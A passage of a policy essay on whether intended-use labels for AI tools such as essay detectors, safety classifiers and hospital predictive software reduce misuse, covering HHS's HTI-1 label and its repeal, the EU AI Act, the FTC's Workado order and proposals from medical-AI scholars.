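Another approach is to make users stop and check. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that made people examine an AI's plan for a writing task. People were slightly better at judging whether the plan contained errors when the prompts asked about its assumptions than when they asked "what if" questions, but neither kind of prompt was significantly better than no prompt.

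The closest experiment to a test of AI detectors seems to be *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), which tested how people use an AI lie detector. When the AI labelled a statement a lie with high confidence, people's ratings differed from its rating by an average of 40 points with a less accurate version and 26 points with a more accurate one. When it labelled a statement true with the same confidence, the gaps were 23 and 15 points. So people may be reluctant to accept an accusation even from a fairly good detector. At some universities, people have instead accepted accusations too readily, perhaps because an instructor who runs a detector already suspects the student.

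There is less evidence on complete labels. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short card describing an AI system's purpose, data, accuracy, risks and benefits with a longer report containing much the same content. Each of 235 participants (65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public) used the card for one system and the report for another, and wrote an email recommending or opposing each system. Two of the researchers graded the emails without knowing which document the writer had used. Emails based on the card scored 1.0 to 1.4 points higher on a scale of 1 to 5, and participants finished the task 1 to 2.5 minutes faster with the card.

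This is good evidence for short labels over long ones, but the study had no group without a document. Emails also earned higher grades for being well argued, whatever their position, so the grades don't show whether people made better decisions.

A label's contents can also change what readers care about. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), people who saw AI labels with a rating for energy use became more interested in energy. A detector label that gives the most space to overall accuracy might similarly distract a buyer from the false positive rate.

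### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that compulsory disclosure usually fails, whether it concerns loans, medical consent or online privacy. They say it works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it well, and people read, understand and use it.

They also think simpler forms can't solve the problem. Many of the decisions are complicated, so a short form leaves out things that matter and a long one goes unread. Each disclosure also competes for attention with all the others a person receives. They argue that lawmakers like disclosure anyway because it costs the government little, offends few people, and can take the place of rules that would do more.

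Much of the evidence on individual readers suggests that they often don't read labels. Some sites that run waived medical tests did not have the current instructions, and American hospital staff seem to rarely open the AI descriptions that federal rules require in health-record software. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) found that only one or two of every 1,000 people shopping for software online opened the licence agreement.

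Defenders of disclosure reply that a label can help people who never read it, because an expert buyer can read it on behalf of thousands of others. *Association Between FDA Black Box Warnings and Medicare Formulary Coverage Changes* (2017) studied the lists of drugs that Medicare plans cover. After the FDA added boxed warnings to drugs with safer alternatives, some plans dropped the drugs or required doctors to get approval first. Patients on those plans had some protection even if their doctor had missed the warning. But a substantial share of the plans made no change, so expert buyers don't reliably act on warnings either.

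Labels can also change what companies sell. In 2006, the United States began requiring food labels to list trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease. Manufacturers removed them from many products, partly because competitors could advertise "0 grams". Blood levels of trans fats in white American adults fell by 58% between 2000 and 2009, though publicity and local bans also contributed to the fall.

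Warnings may also change behaviour through the courts. A patient who sues a doctor can often use a drug's package insert as evidence of what a careful doctor would have done, and a manufacturer that failed to warn may be liable too. There seem to be few measurements of how much this legal risk changes doctors' behaviour. Fear of being sued may also lead manufacturers to add so many warnings that readers ignore them all.

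Ben-Shahar and Schneider are mostly right that ordinary readers make little use of disclosures, but their critics have some evidence that disclosure can work by other routes, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A label for an AI detector would probably do more good if lawmakers wrote it for the university's purchasing office and appeal panel than if they expected every instructor to study it.

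### Lessons for an institution that uses a detector

Doctors are probably a better comparison for instructors than home-test users are, since doctors and instructors are both professionals who make similar decisions repeatedly. The cisapride warning required a doctor to check the patient's other drugs and illnesses each time. Turnitin's advice not to rely on the score alone is similar, because the instructor must find and weigh other evidence in each case. An instruction such as "Ignore any score on an essay of under 300 words" is closer to the warnings that worked.

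The AI experiments suggest putting a warning next to the result it concerns. For example, a detector's report on a heavily formulaic essay could state that such essays have a higher false positive rate. The experiments give less support to a permanent banner saying that AI can make mistakes, or to a headline accuracy figure, which may make an instructor trust the score more. Nobody seems to have tested whether a table of predictive values would help instructors.

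A strong warning could also deter people too much, as the one on varenicline did. An instructor who reads that detectors are biased against second-language writers might stop investigating any of their essays, including those that AI wrote. This may be acceptable to a university that mainly wants to avoid false accusations, but a safety team could cause much more harm by ignoring an evaluation that correctly detected a danger.

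Less of this evidence applies to safety classifiers, because the software often blocks a message without anyone reading a warning. A label could influence only the developer who chooses the classifier and sets its threshold. The card experiment is the closest to that situation, and to a company reading an evaluation report, but it did not measure the choices made in either.

No published trial seems to have randomly given instructors, content moderators or safety teams an intended-use label and recorded what they did. A trial on AI detectors would be fairly easy to run. Researchers who know who wrote a flagged essay could show it to instructors, with or without a label, and ask whether they would report the student. If 30% would report an innocent student without the label and 20% with it, about 300 instructors in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. A university could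 repeat the test a term later to see whether the effect had lasted.

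## Labelling duties already tried on AI tools

American health care has come closest to a full-scale trial of intended-use labels for AI. Since January 2025, makers of certified health-record software have had to describe the predictive tools they supply, including what each tool is for and where not to use it. This duty ends on December 28, 2026. The European Union's AI Act contains a stricter duty, which will not apply before December 2027. US regulators have also used ordinary advertising law against a company that overstated the accuracy of its AI detector.

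### Labels for predictive tools in health records

Hospital record software often includes tools that predict what will happen to a patient, such as alerts that estimate whether a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a certification programme for this software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's programmes for sharing records, so developers that sell to hospitals practically need it.

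HHS announced the labelling duty in December 2023 as part of the HTI-1 rule, which took effect on March 11, 2024, according to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* page. The duty applies to certified software, which 78% of office-based physicians and more than 96% of hospitals used, according to the announcement (HHS, 2023).

HTI-1 required developers to supply "source attributes" by the end of 2024. The 31 attributes for a predictive tool resembled a package insert. They covered who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, its performance and how the developer would maintain it. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a professional society for health technology, also lists out-of-scope uses among the attributes. In this respect the AI label was better designed than the US package insert, which has no obvious place for such uses.

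The description had to be in plain language, but the developer could put it behind a link, so a doctor who received a sepsis alert might see nothing about its limits. The experiments on AI advice suggest that people respond best to a warning that appears beside the result it concerns.

HTI-1 also treated minor and serious tools alike. The law firm DLA Piper points out in *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) that the definition of a predictive tool did not depend on its risk or intended use. The definition covered software that supports decisions with a model trained on data. A developer might therefore have to write the same 31 entries for a tool that predicts missed appointments as for one that predicts sepsis.

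HTI-1 required developers to describe the predictive tools they supplied and to manage the tools' risks. It did not require hospitals to read the descriptions or keep to the intended use. Unlike a clinical laboratory that modifies a test, a hospital that used an adult sepsis model on children did not have to show under HTI-1 that the model worked for children, even if the label listed them as out of scope.

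### The proposal to end the label

On December 29, 2025, HHS proposed abolishing the label, less than a year after developers had to start supplying it. The proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), gives several reasons.

One was a change of government policy. When HHS adopted HTI-1, it cited two of President Biden's executive orders, one on racial equity and one on AI safety. President Trump revoked both in January 2025 and told agencies to review what they had done under the AI order. HHS acknowledged that it had proposed the labels more than six months before that order existed, but said many of its assumptions and aims had matched the order's.

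The reason that matters most for labels in general is that nobody seemed to be reading them. Software developers had told HHS that most clinicians lacked the time or the technical background to use the information while caring for patients. HHS added that it had "no publicly available evidence" that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened an attribute. It also had no public evidence that the labels had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm or test an algorithm on local patients. HHS concluded that it had been wrong to expect hospitals and clinicians to find the information valuable when they chose or used a tool.

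That evidence is thin. The report about clinicians came from a letter by the EHR Association, a trade group for the companies that had to produce the labels. The companies may well be right, since doctors are busy and often ignore drug warnings too. But hospitals had no reason to publish records of who read the labels, so HHS would probably have lacked public evidence even if some hospitals used them regularly. Developers could presumably have counted how often users opened the labels in their software, but the proposal cites no such count.

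HHS also said that the savings it had predicted were not appearing. In HTI-1, it had estimated that better information would lead hospitals to choose more accurate tools, which could save up to $3 billion over ten years on sepsis alone. Two years later, it had found no published research showing that the labels had improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI. However, the labels had been available for only a year, and researchers usually need longer than that to collect patient data and publish a study. The $3 billion forecast also relied on assumptions about what hospitals would do, so the failure to confirm it is weak evidence of whether the labels worked.

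Developers objected that the duty was unfair as well as expensive. They had to label their tools because their software was certified, while other technology companies could sell hospitals similar tools without labels. HHS conceded that it lacked the power to treat similar technologies alike. Their objection is a good argument against the scope of HTI-1, although Congress could address it by extending the duty to the other companies.

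Some of the burden came from a related requirement that certified software support predictive tools using any item in a standard set of patient data. The set included telephone numbers, which are unlikely to help predict an illness. HHS proposed limiting the requirement to more useful data, such as medications, allergies and clinical notes. A legislator could narrow the requirement in the same way and keep the label.

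HHS estimated that the whole proposal, most of which did not concern AI, would save developers $1.53 billion. It expected no costs from the deregulation itself and did not estimate the value of the information that hospitals would lose. FDA, by contrast, had estimated both the savings and the public's loss when it withdrew its rule on laboratory-developed tests.

### The final rule and the objections

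HHS announced the final rule, HTI-5, on October 26, 2026. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that it removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, revises 7 and keeps 39. HHS had proposed to remove 34 but dropped 20 of those removals, including the removal of basic privacy and security requirements. It went ahead with its proposal to remove the AI label. HTI-5 ends the duties to display the source attributes, keep them up to date and manage the tools' risks.

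The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, except for three amendments that follow on January 1, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by the government's audit office, GAO. The labelling duty will then have lasted just under two years.

HHS now estimates savings of $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year. This is slightly more than its estimate for the proposal, even though the proposal would have removed more than twice as many criteria. Most of the savings may come from changes common to both versions, possibly including the end of the label, or HHS may have changed its method. The $1.55 billion is certainly not the cost of the label alone.

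HHS's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), says that it removes "burdensome and unnecessary requirements" to promote innovation and give hospitals more choice of software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog essay that criticises the decision, summarises the reasons for dropping the label: clinicians rarely opened it during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

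The last reason is the weakest, because the overlap is only partial. Many of the predictive tools in record software fall outside FDA's review of medical devices, as Nonalgorithmic notes, so only the rule against discrimination covers them. A sepsis alert that misses half of all cases in every group of patients might still comply with that rule.

Most of the public comments on the label opposed removing it, according to the same essay. The California Attorney General's Office (2026), in a letter on the proposal, compared the attributes to a nutrition label. Some commenters answered the point about clinicians by arguing that the label's real readers were the hospital staff who buy AI tools, approve them and investigate when something goes wrong. These staff could ask for the label before a tool was put into use and later compare the developer's promises with the tool's record.

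If the commenters are right, how often people open a label is a poor measure of its value. Suppose a hospital's sepsis alert goes off 10,000 times a year and no doctor ever opens its label. The label would still have been useful if the hospital's AI committee read it once, saw that the developer had never tested the tool on children, and turned the alert off in the children's ward.

HHS had encouraged the focus on clinicians, since its 2023 announcement presented the labels as information for "clinical users". But its savings estimate depended on hospitals choosing better tools, so the labels were meant for buyers too. HHS also considered administrators when it proposed ending the label, since its remark about missing evidence covered them.

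The defenders have little evidence of their own. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, an online guide to the rule, says that several academic medical centres adopted the format for their internal AI records. If so, at least some people in charge of AI found the list of attributes useful. An example of a hospital rejecting or restricting a tool because of its label would be much better evidence, but the blog essay gives none.

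### How much the health-record episode can prove

Nobody seems to have measured how often hospitals used predictive tools on the wrong patients or for the wrong decisions before or after the duty began. HHS's evidence concerns whether people read the labels and whether care improved in general. The episode therefore cannot show whether labels reduce such misuse.

Any effect of the duty would have been hard to detect anyway, because developers of certified software all faced the same deadline, leaving no obvious group of similar hospitals without labels for comparison. The duty was also in force for only two years, and hospitals keep their record software for much longer. A hospital that chose its tools in 2023 may not have made a major purchase in that time, so labels meant for buyers had few chances to influence anyone.

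Developers supplied labels across most of the US hospital market within about a year of the rule's adoption, which is some evidence that a duty of this kind is practical, even if it is expensive. The episode also supports the experiments in which people made little use of general information about a product. The 31 facts were behind a link and nobody was obliged to read them, so they were probably never going to change how doctors treat patients.

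HTI-1 produced no record of what hospitals did with their predictive tools. A record like the one from Medicare's WISeR pilot would have helped. In the pilot, AI companies help decide whether Medicare will approve certain treatments in six states. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the pilot's records. According to Nonalgorithmic, they show that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians' review. Clinicians therefore reversed more than half of the AI's refusals. These figures show how often the AI's first answer stood, but not whether anyone used it outside its stated purpose.

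The end of the duty could teach researchers more than its start did. Hospitals can still demand the 31 attributes in their contracts, as recommended in the blog essay, but only some will. Researchers could compare how the two groups use the same tool. The groups would differ in other ways, because a hospital that insists on a label is probably more careful in general, but even a rough comparison would be better evidence than HHS had when it made its decision.

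### Purpose and misuse in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bases most of its duties on the maker's "intended purpose", as EU law on diagnostic tests does. Both laws take sales material into account when determining that purpose, so an advertisement can widen the purpose of an AI system even if the instructions are narrow.

The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. One example is an instructor treating a detector's score as proof of cheating, which a maker could foresee because universities have reported many such cases. The maker of a high-risk system must assess the risks of this misuse as well as those of proper use. Forbidding the practice in its terms of service would not remove that duty.

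Article 13 sets out the instructions that must come with a high-risk system. The maker has to state:

- the intended purpose
- the level of accuracy, how the maker measured it, and the circumstances that could change it
- known or foreseeable situations, including misuse, in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people, and what input data it needs
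- how people should oversee the system and interpret its output
- the maintenance it needs, and any changes to it that the maker has already planned.

The list is similar to the one for a package insert, and in some ways it suits AI better. The item on particular groups could require a maker to publish a false positive rate for people writing in a second language. The item on planned changes covers changes made to the software after sale. However, like the US insert rule, Article 13 does not mention the base rate or set a general minimum for accuracy.

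Article 26 goes further than US law on diagnostic tests because it applies to the user. A deployer of a high-risk system must take suitable measures to use it according to the instructions, and must assign oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to act. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant to the system's intended purpose. When the system helps make decisions about people, the deployer generally has to tell them. A university that ran a high-risk detector on lists or computer code that the maker had excluded would be responsible for that misuse.

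Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the maker's duties if it changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that the system becomes high-risk, or if it substantially modifies a system that was already high-risk. Changing the purpose that the maker assessed counts as a substantial modification. The deployer must then manage the system's risks, document it, test it and show that it meets the Act's requirements, much as a US laboratory must validate a modified test. The original maker must cooperate and share information, unless it clearly ruled out turning the system into a high-risk one.

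It is less clear what counts as changing the purpose. A university that adopted a written policy of grading essays by their AI score would probably have changed it. The case is harder if one instructor graded this way against the university's rules. The university might argue that it had only failed to prevent misuse, which would breach Article 26 but burden it much less than being treated as the maker.

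A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. Each member state decides how far to fine public bodies, which include many European universities. People also gain some rights. For example, a student punished by a university on the basis of a high-risk system's output could ask for an explanation of the system's role.

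For most uses on the high-risk list, makers assess their own systems, and no regulator has to approve the instructions before sale. But makers must register these systems in an EU database, generally with the instructions for use, and most of the database will be public. An accused student or a journalist could then look up a detector's stated limits without asking the university. FDA does not offer a similar way to look up the instructions for the many diagnostic tests it clears.

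### Whether the AI Act covers the three kinds of tool

Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices or lifts, or if its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The table applies Annex III to some typical uses.

| Use | Is it high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Watching students through a webcam during an exam | Yes | The list includes detecting prohibited behaviour during tests |
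| Checking take-home essays for AI writing | Unclear | Coursework may not be a "test" |
| Rejecting job applications that AI seems to have written | Probably | The list includes filtering applications |
| Blocking harmful messages to a chatbot | Usually not | The list does not include content moderation |
| Monitoring employees' messages for misconduct | Probably | The list includes monitoring workers' behaviour |
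| Deciding whether a model is safe to release | No | The list has no such purpose |

Whether Annex III covers an essay detector depends on what counts as a test. The annex covers systems intended for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests", but the Act does not define a test. An essay written in an exam hall would presumably qualify, but one written at home over three weeks might not, even though it can count for just as much of the final mark.

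Another entry on the list covers systems for evaluating what students have learned. Turnitin could argue that its detector falls outside this entry because it assesses who wrote a text, not what the student learned, and because its purpose is to start a conversation. Pangram would find this harder to argue because its sales page for schools promotes its detector for grading.

A system with a listed purpose can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. A detector's maker could argue that a flag is preparatory because an instructor must look for other evidence. Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption, but lawyers could dispute whether estimating whether a named student cheated counts as profiling.

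A maker that writes "never use this score as the sole basis for a penalty" gives students some protection, but it also strengthens its case for avoiding the duties in Articles 13 and 26. Diagnostic law also rewards narrow claims, but the FDA often reviews those claims before sale, whereas the maker of an AI detector judges its own first. Article 25 reduces the problem by making a university responsible if it turns a tool that wasn't high-risk into one that is. But if the university doesn't realise that it has done so, there may be nobody to supply the missing tests or instructions.

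Whether a detector of fake images and recordings is high-risk depends more on who uses it than on the technology. The high-risk list includes systems that police use to judge how reliable evidence is, so a deepfake detector sold to detectives for that purpose is probably high-risk, while the same detector sold to a newspaper is not. An early draft of the Act listed police deepfake detectors separately, but legislators dropped that entry.

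A safety classifier such as Llama Guard will usually fall outside the list. The Act treats a "safety component" as high-risk only in settings such as regulated products and critical infrastructure, although its definition of the term seems at first to fit a classifier that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous advice. The same classifier could therefore be covered if it were built into a medical device, but would not be in a homework app. An employer that used it to look for misconduct in staff messages would probably be changing the classifier's purpose to a high-risk one, and would become responsible as its maker under Article 25.

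Evaluations fit the Act worst. A benchmark is usually a set of questions and a scoring method, not an AI system, so the Act has nothing to classify. An AI model that grades the answers is a system, but grading other models is not on the list. Since August 2025, a separate part of the Act has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for serious risks and document the methods and results. These companies must explain their own testing to regulators, but a benchmark's designer doesn't have to state which decisions the benchmark can support.

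### The postponement

The duties for systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. The resulting amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, took effect on July 27, 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

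Some products may avoid the duties for longer, because systems already on the market when the duties begin generally come under them only after a significant change in design. Systems meant for public authorities also have a separate final deadline. Makers of AI detectors update their products often, but they and the regulators could disagree about which updates are significant.

The AI Act's duties are therefore set out in detail, but there are no results yet. Its approach is more promising than HTI-1's, because it requires deployers to follow the label and backs this with a fine, whereas HTI-1 only made a label available. Nobody yet knows whether European universities would change their behaviour. The delay leaves time to collect the evidence that HHS lacked. A group of universities could record in 2027 how often instructors act on a score alone, and researchers could repeat the count once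 the duties apply.

### The Workado order

American advertising law already applies to the makers of AI detectors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that make false or unsupported claims about their products. In April 2025, it announced a settlement with Workado, which sold an "AI Content Detector" to people who wanted to know whether AI had written something they found online.

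Workado advertised the detector as 98% accurate, but according to the FTC, independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general text. Workado also said it had developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained only for academic writing.

Workado did the equivalent of selling a diagnostic test for one kind of specimen as if it worked on every kind. The detector might have had a defensible intended use, such as checking academic papers, if the company had tested it for that. A rule like FDA's would have required the company to produce data on blog posts before offering the detector for them, whereas the FTC could act only after customers had bought it.

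The order allows Workado to make claims about how well its detection products work only if the claims are not misleading and the company has reliable evidence for them when it makes them. Workado must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report to the FTC after one year and then annually for three more years. The Commission made the order final in August 2025. Each later violation could cost the company up to $53,088.

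None of these terms requires Workado to state an intended use, publish a false positive rate or list the texts on which its detector is unreliable. A correct accuracy figure would not supply this information either. If half the texts in a test are human, a detector with 53% accuracy could wrongly flag 94% of the human texts and catch all the AI texts, or it could clear every human text and miss 94% of the AI texts. A company could truthfully advertise either detector as 53% accurate, although the first would be disastrous for honest writers and the second merely useless.

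The order may also encourage sellers to say less. A company that makes no claim about accuracy has little to defend, so the safest response to the Workado case might be to remove the accuracy figure from its website. If sellers had a duty to declare accuracy, leaving the figure out would be a violation.

The case did not address how customers used the results. An editor who had stopped hiring a freelance writer because of Workado's detector would have received an email about the settlement, but the order did not require the company to contact the writer. The editor could also keep using the detector. If the 98% claim had been true, the FTC would have had no case against Workado, even if every customer had punished people based on a single score.

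The FTC can also act against the users of a tool, through its power over unfair business practices. In December 2023, it announced a settlement that banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. The FTC alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches, that staff had followed and accused innocent customers, and that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. An employer or publisher that relied recklessly on an AI detector could in principle face a similar case. But the FTC has to show substantial harm to consumers, and it generally has no authority over public universities or genuine non-profit ones, where most of the documented accusations have been made.

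## Proposals for AI tool labels, and a specimen

The most detailed proposals for labelling AI tools come from people who study or regulate medical AI. Some want better labels, while others think a label achieves little unless the software or the law also restricts the user.

### Labels modelled on drugs and food

Ghassemi and Nsoesie's 2024 proposal is based on the prescription drug label. Ghassemi told MIT News that a label should make obvious the time, place and manner of a model's intended use. Time matters because, for example, a model trained on data from the Covid-19 pandemic, when medical practice was unusual, may have learned patterns that no longer apply. Place matters because models tend to perform worse outside the places where developers trained them. The label would list a model's "ingredients" (its data), completed studies, side effects and warnings.

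The manner of use matters most for generative models, which can do many tasks. Ghassemi gives the example of a model that a developer has tested for turning clinical notes into billing codes. A hospital could use it to decide which patients see a specialist, though nobody has tested it for that. The label should therefore name unapproved uses as well as approved ones.

Developers and deployers would write the first version of the label, and somebody would check their claims before use. For health care tools, Ghassemi suggests that HHS agencies could be involved. This check is the hardest part to copy for an essay detector because no agency has that job, and an unchecked label would differ little from Turnitin's help page.

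Gerke (2023), in *"Nutrition Facts Labels" for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices*, prefers the design of a food label. Gerke, a law professor, lists eleven kinds of information:

- identifiers, such as the version and approval date
- the type of model, including whether a user can check its reasoning
- characteristics, such as whether it needs a prescription
- indications for use, including the target population and the role of the output
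- validation and performance, with results from every test site
- details of the data sets
- preparation before use
- limitations, warnings and contraindications
- alternatives to the product
- privacy and security
- contact details and the date of the last update.

All this should fit on one page that appears when the software opens, with the details in separate instructions. If the model keeps learning, the manufacturer should keep updating the label and notify users; otherwise nobody can tell which uses are still on-label. Gerke also suggests that the FDA require manufacturers to show that users understand a product from its label alone, as it did for Apple's heart-rhythm app.

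Gerke answers the usual objection that nobody reads labels by saying that people should still be able to choose whether to read them. That is a good argument for a right to information, but it doesn't show that labels reduce misuse. Gerke claims only that a well-designed label may prevent some misuse. She also insists that a label must not excuse a bad product. If a skin-cancer tool misses melanomas on dark skin because its developer trained it mainly on white patients, the FDA should keep it off the market.

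In *Medical AI and Contextual Bias* (2019), the law professor Nicholson Price accepts that labels may have some benefit, but points out that nobody yet knows which differences between hospitals a label should mention, and that doctors often ignore labels anyway. Worse, a label that doctors obeyed could do harm. Developers mostly train medical AI at well-funded hospitals, so a label restricting it to similar hospitals would exclude the clinics with the fewest specialists, which might benefit most.

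This objection applies to some AI tools more than others. A student loses nothing if a university decides not to run a detector on an essay. But if a safety classifier is labelled "not for use in Hausa" and a Nigerian company therefore runs no classifier, its users may be worse off than with a mediocre one. A label that gave the measured error rates in Hausa would let the company compare using the classifier with using none.

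### Limits built into the product

Participants in a workshop wanted makers to limit what the software can do. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's regulator of medical devices, held the workshop on February 5, 2026, with people from industry, medicine, academia and patient groups. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports their views and states that it is not an MHRA policy position.

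The workshop discussed products built on large language models, including an AI health coach that its maker presents as a wellness tool. The maker's intentions do not fully determine the model's output, so the coach might still tell a user that a blood test shows anaemia.

The participants thought a disclaimer such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" was not enough. They suggested that makers restrict a tool to predefined kinds of question, turn off diagnoses in tools that are not for clinicians, and have the software recommend professional advice when a user enters something high-risk. They also wanted makers to check performance data and customer reviews for signs of off-label use, and to avoid names like "Clinical Companion" for non-clinical tools. People could report out-of-scope use through a system like those for security flaws.

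Turnitin's refusal to score short essays is a limit of this kind. A detector could go further and hide its score until the instructor had recorded some other evidence, although an instructor in a hurry could type anything to see the score. The software also has to recognise the cases it should refuse, and while it can count words, it can't reliably tell whether the writer learned English as a second language.

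The participants saw that strict limits could drive people away, because a patient whose regulated health app refuses to answer can ask a general chatbot without those limits. They therefore recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice, which would require control over every popular chatbot. Strict limits on AI detectors would have the same problem, since instructors can turn to free ones.

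Monitoring has limits too. In a later article, *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, Price argues that medical AI errors often go unnoticed, and that problems such as worse performance for certain groups don't fit the usual reporting systems. For example, people may not notice that a classifier blocks text in one dialect more often than in another unless they look for the pattern.

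British policy is still developing. MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) lists updated guidance on intended purpose among the wider programme's recommendations. In September, a national commission published its own recommendations. According to HTN, a health technology news site, these include more transparency for device users. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) says a cross-government response will follow.

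### Rules for off-label use of medical AI

*Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (Davis, 2024) proposes requiring makers to consider foreseeable off-label uses before FDA approves a product, and to describe the dangers in the user manual. Davis wants a binding rule, with a review perhaps every five years, and continued monitoring of products that change as they learn. FDA cannot directly regulate how doctors practise, so state medical boards would set professional standards and could require training in the risks of AI. The FTC could penalise makers that fail to correct an algorithm they know is faulty.

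Davis expects manufacturers to complain of delays, and answers that warnings would also protect them from lawsuits. A bigger problem is that describing an off-label use in a manual may make it look normal. A manufacturer worried about lawsuits might also list every use it can think of, which would make the likely ones hard to find. For AI detectors, there would be nobody to carry out part of the plan, since no board licenses university instructors.

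People disagree about whether off-label use of medical AI is ever acceptable. In a pilot survey for *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, some respondents feared that a strict rule would stifle innovation, and one suggested requiring ethical approval instead. Others thought professionals should keep to the designed purpose because that use was most likely to have been evaluated.

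Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that AI should not be regulated under device law. A doctor can judge a new use for a catheter from its physical properties, such as its width and flow rate. Doctors can't do this with drugs. Adderall, a drug for attention disorders, also suppresses appetite, an effect discovered through testing. Kim considers a machine-learning model more like a drug, because nobody can predict from the model's structure how well it will do a new task.

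Many AI products can also do more than their labels say. Kim's example is Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, which alerts doctors to scans that may show a stroke so that they look at those scans sooner. To do this, the software has to recognise signs of stroke. Doctors who find its alerts reliable may gradually start to treat them as diagnoses, although Kim cites no hospital where this has happened.

Kim considers three reforms. Congress could amend device law to require that an AI product match an existing product on recent data before it is cleared, and to let FDA refuse clearance because of uses the maker did not propose. It could move medical AI to FDA's drug centre, though Kim notes that the centre would have to build expertise in AI and would struggle with frequent software updates. Or it could create a new centre, an option Kim considers because he doubts that either the device centre or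 the drug centre would suit AI in the long run.

The argument for testing each use separately is convincing, and it applies equally to a detector that works on essays but might not work on résumés. But Kim exaggerates in describing clearance as a route with no testing requirements. Accurature's drug cup went through clearance, and FDA's summary contains plenty of accuracy data. Refusing a product because it can do more than its label says would also exclude almost anything built on a general language model.

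### Duties on the user

Lawmakers could instead regulate the organisation that acts on the result. One option is local validation, in which the deployer tests the tool on its own cases before using it. Gerke's label could include an instruction to do this. Kim cites a review of 86 AI systems for reading medical scans, 70 of which did worse on data from outside the development dataset. About half lost five percentage points or less, but a few lost more than 20.

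A university could estimate a detector's false positive rate fairly cheaply by running it on essays written before ChatGPT was released. If the detector flagged 15 of 3,000 essays, the rate would be 0.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 0.8%. The result would be misleading if the maker had trained the detector on the same essays, and the test would not measure how much AI text the detector misses. Small colleges might lack the staff or the archive for this, but several could share one test if their students were similar.

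A second option is to require confirmation, as the federal rules on workplace drug testing do. But there is no equivalent of mass spectrometry for an essay, so confirmation depends on people. Price gives four reasons why human checks on medical AI fail: the person may not know the right answer, may defer to the software, may lose the relevant skill over time, or may be absent. A related worry from the British workshop was that clinicians who find an AI note-taker accurate will stop checking its notes. A rule requiring confirmation of an AI score would therefore need to specify what evidence counts, such as an essay's version history.

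A stricter option is to restrict who can buy a detector. When FDA approved OraQuick, a rapid HIV test, in 2002, it allowed sales only to clinical laboratories that had a quality assurance programme and whose operators would receive and use the instructions. The people tested also had to receive a leaflet. A similar rule could limit sales of AI detectors to institutions that train their staff, hear appeals and give students the label. The rule would not cover free detectors, though, and could push untrained instructors towards them.

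The last option is to ban adverse decisions that rely on a score alone. US law already does this for lie detectors. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers from using them. An employer investigating a theft may sometimes use a polygraph, but even then cannot dismiss someone over the result without additional supporting evidence.

European data protection law also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person. In December 2023, the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's score can itself count as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A student could argue that a detector's score counts too if the university nearly always follows it. The university would reply that an instructor read the essay, and the two sides would then dispute whether that reading affected the decision.

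A ban of this kind doesn't need the maker's cooperation, and it covers free tools as well as licensed ones. But poor evidence may satisfy it, such as an instructor's remark that the essay "sounded like AI". The ban also can't sensibly apply to every message a classifier blocks, because companies screen too many messages for people to review, but it could apply to account bans and reports to the police.

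### The case for advertising law and contracts

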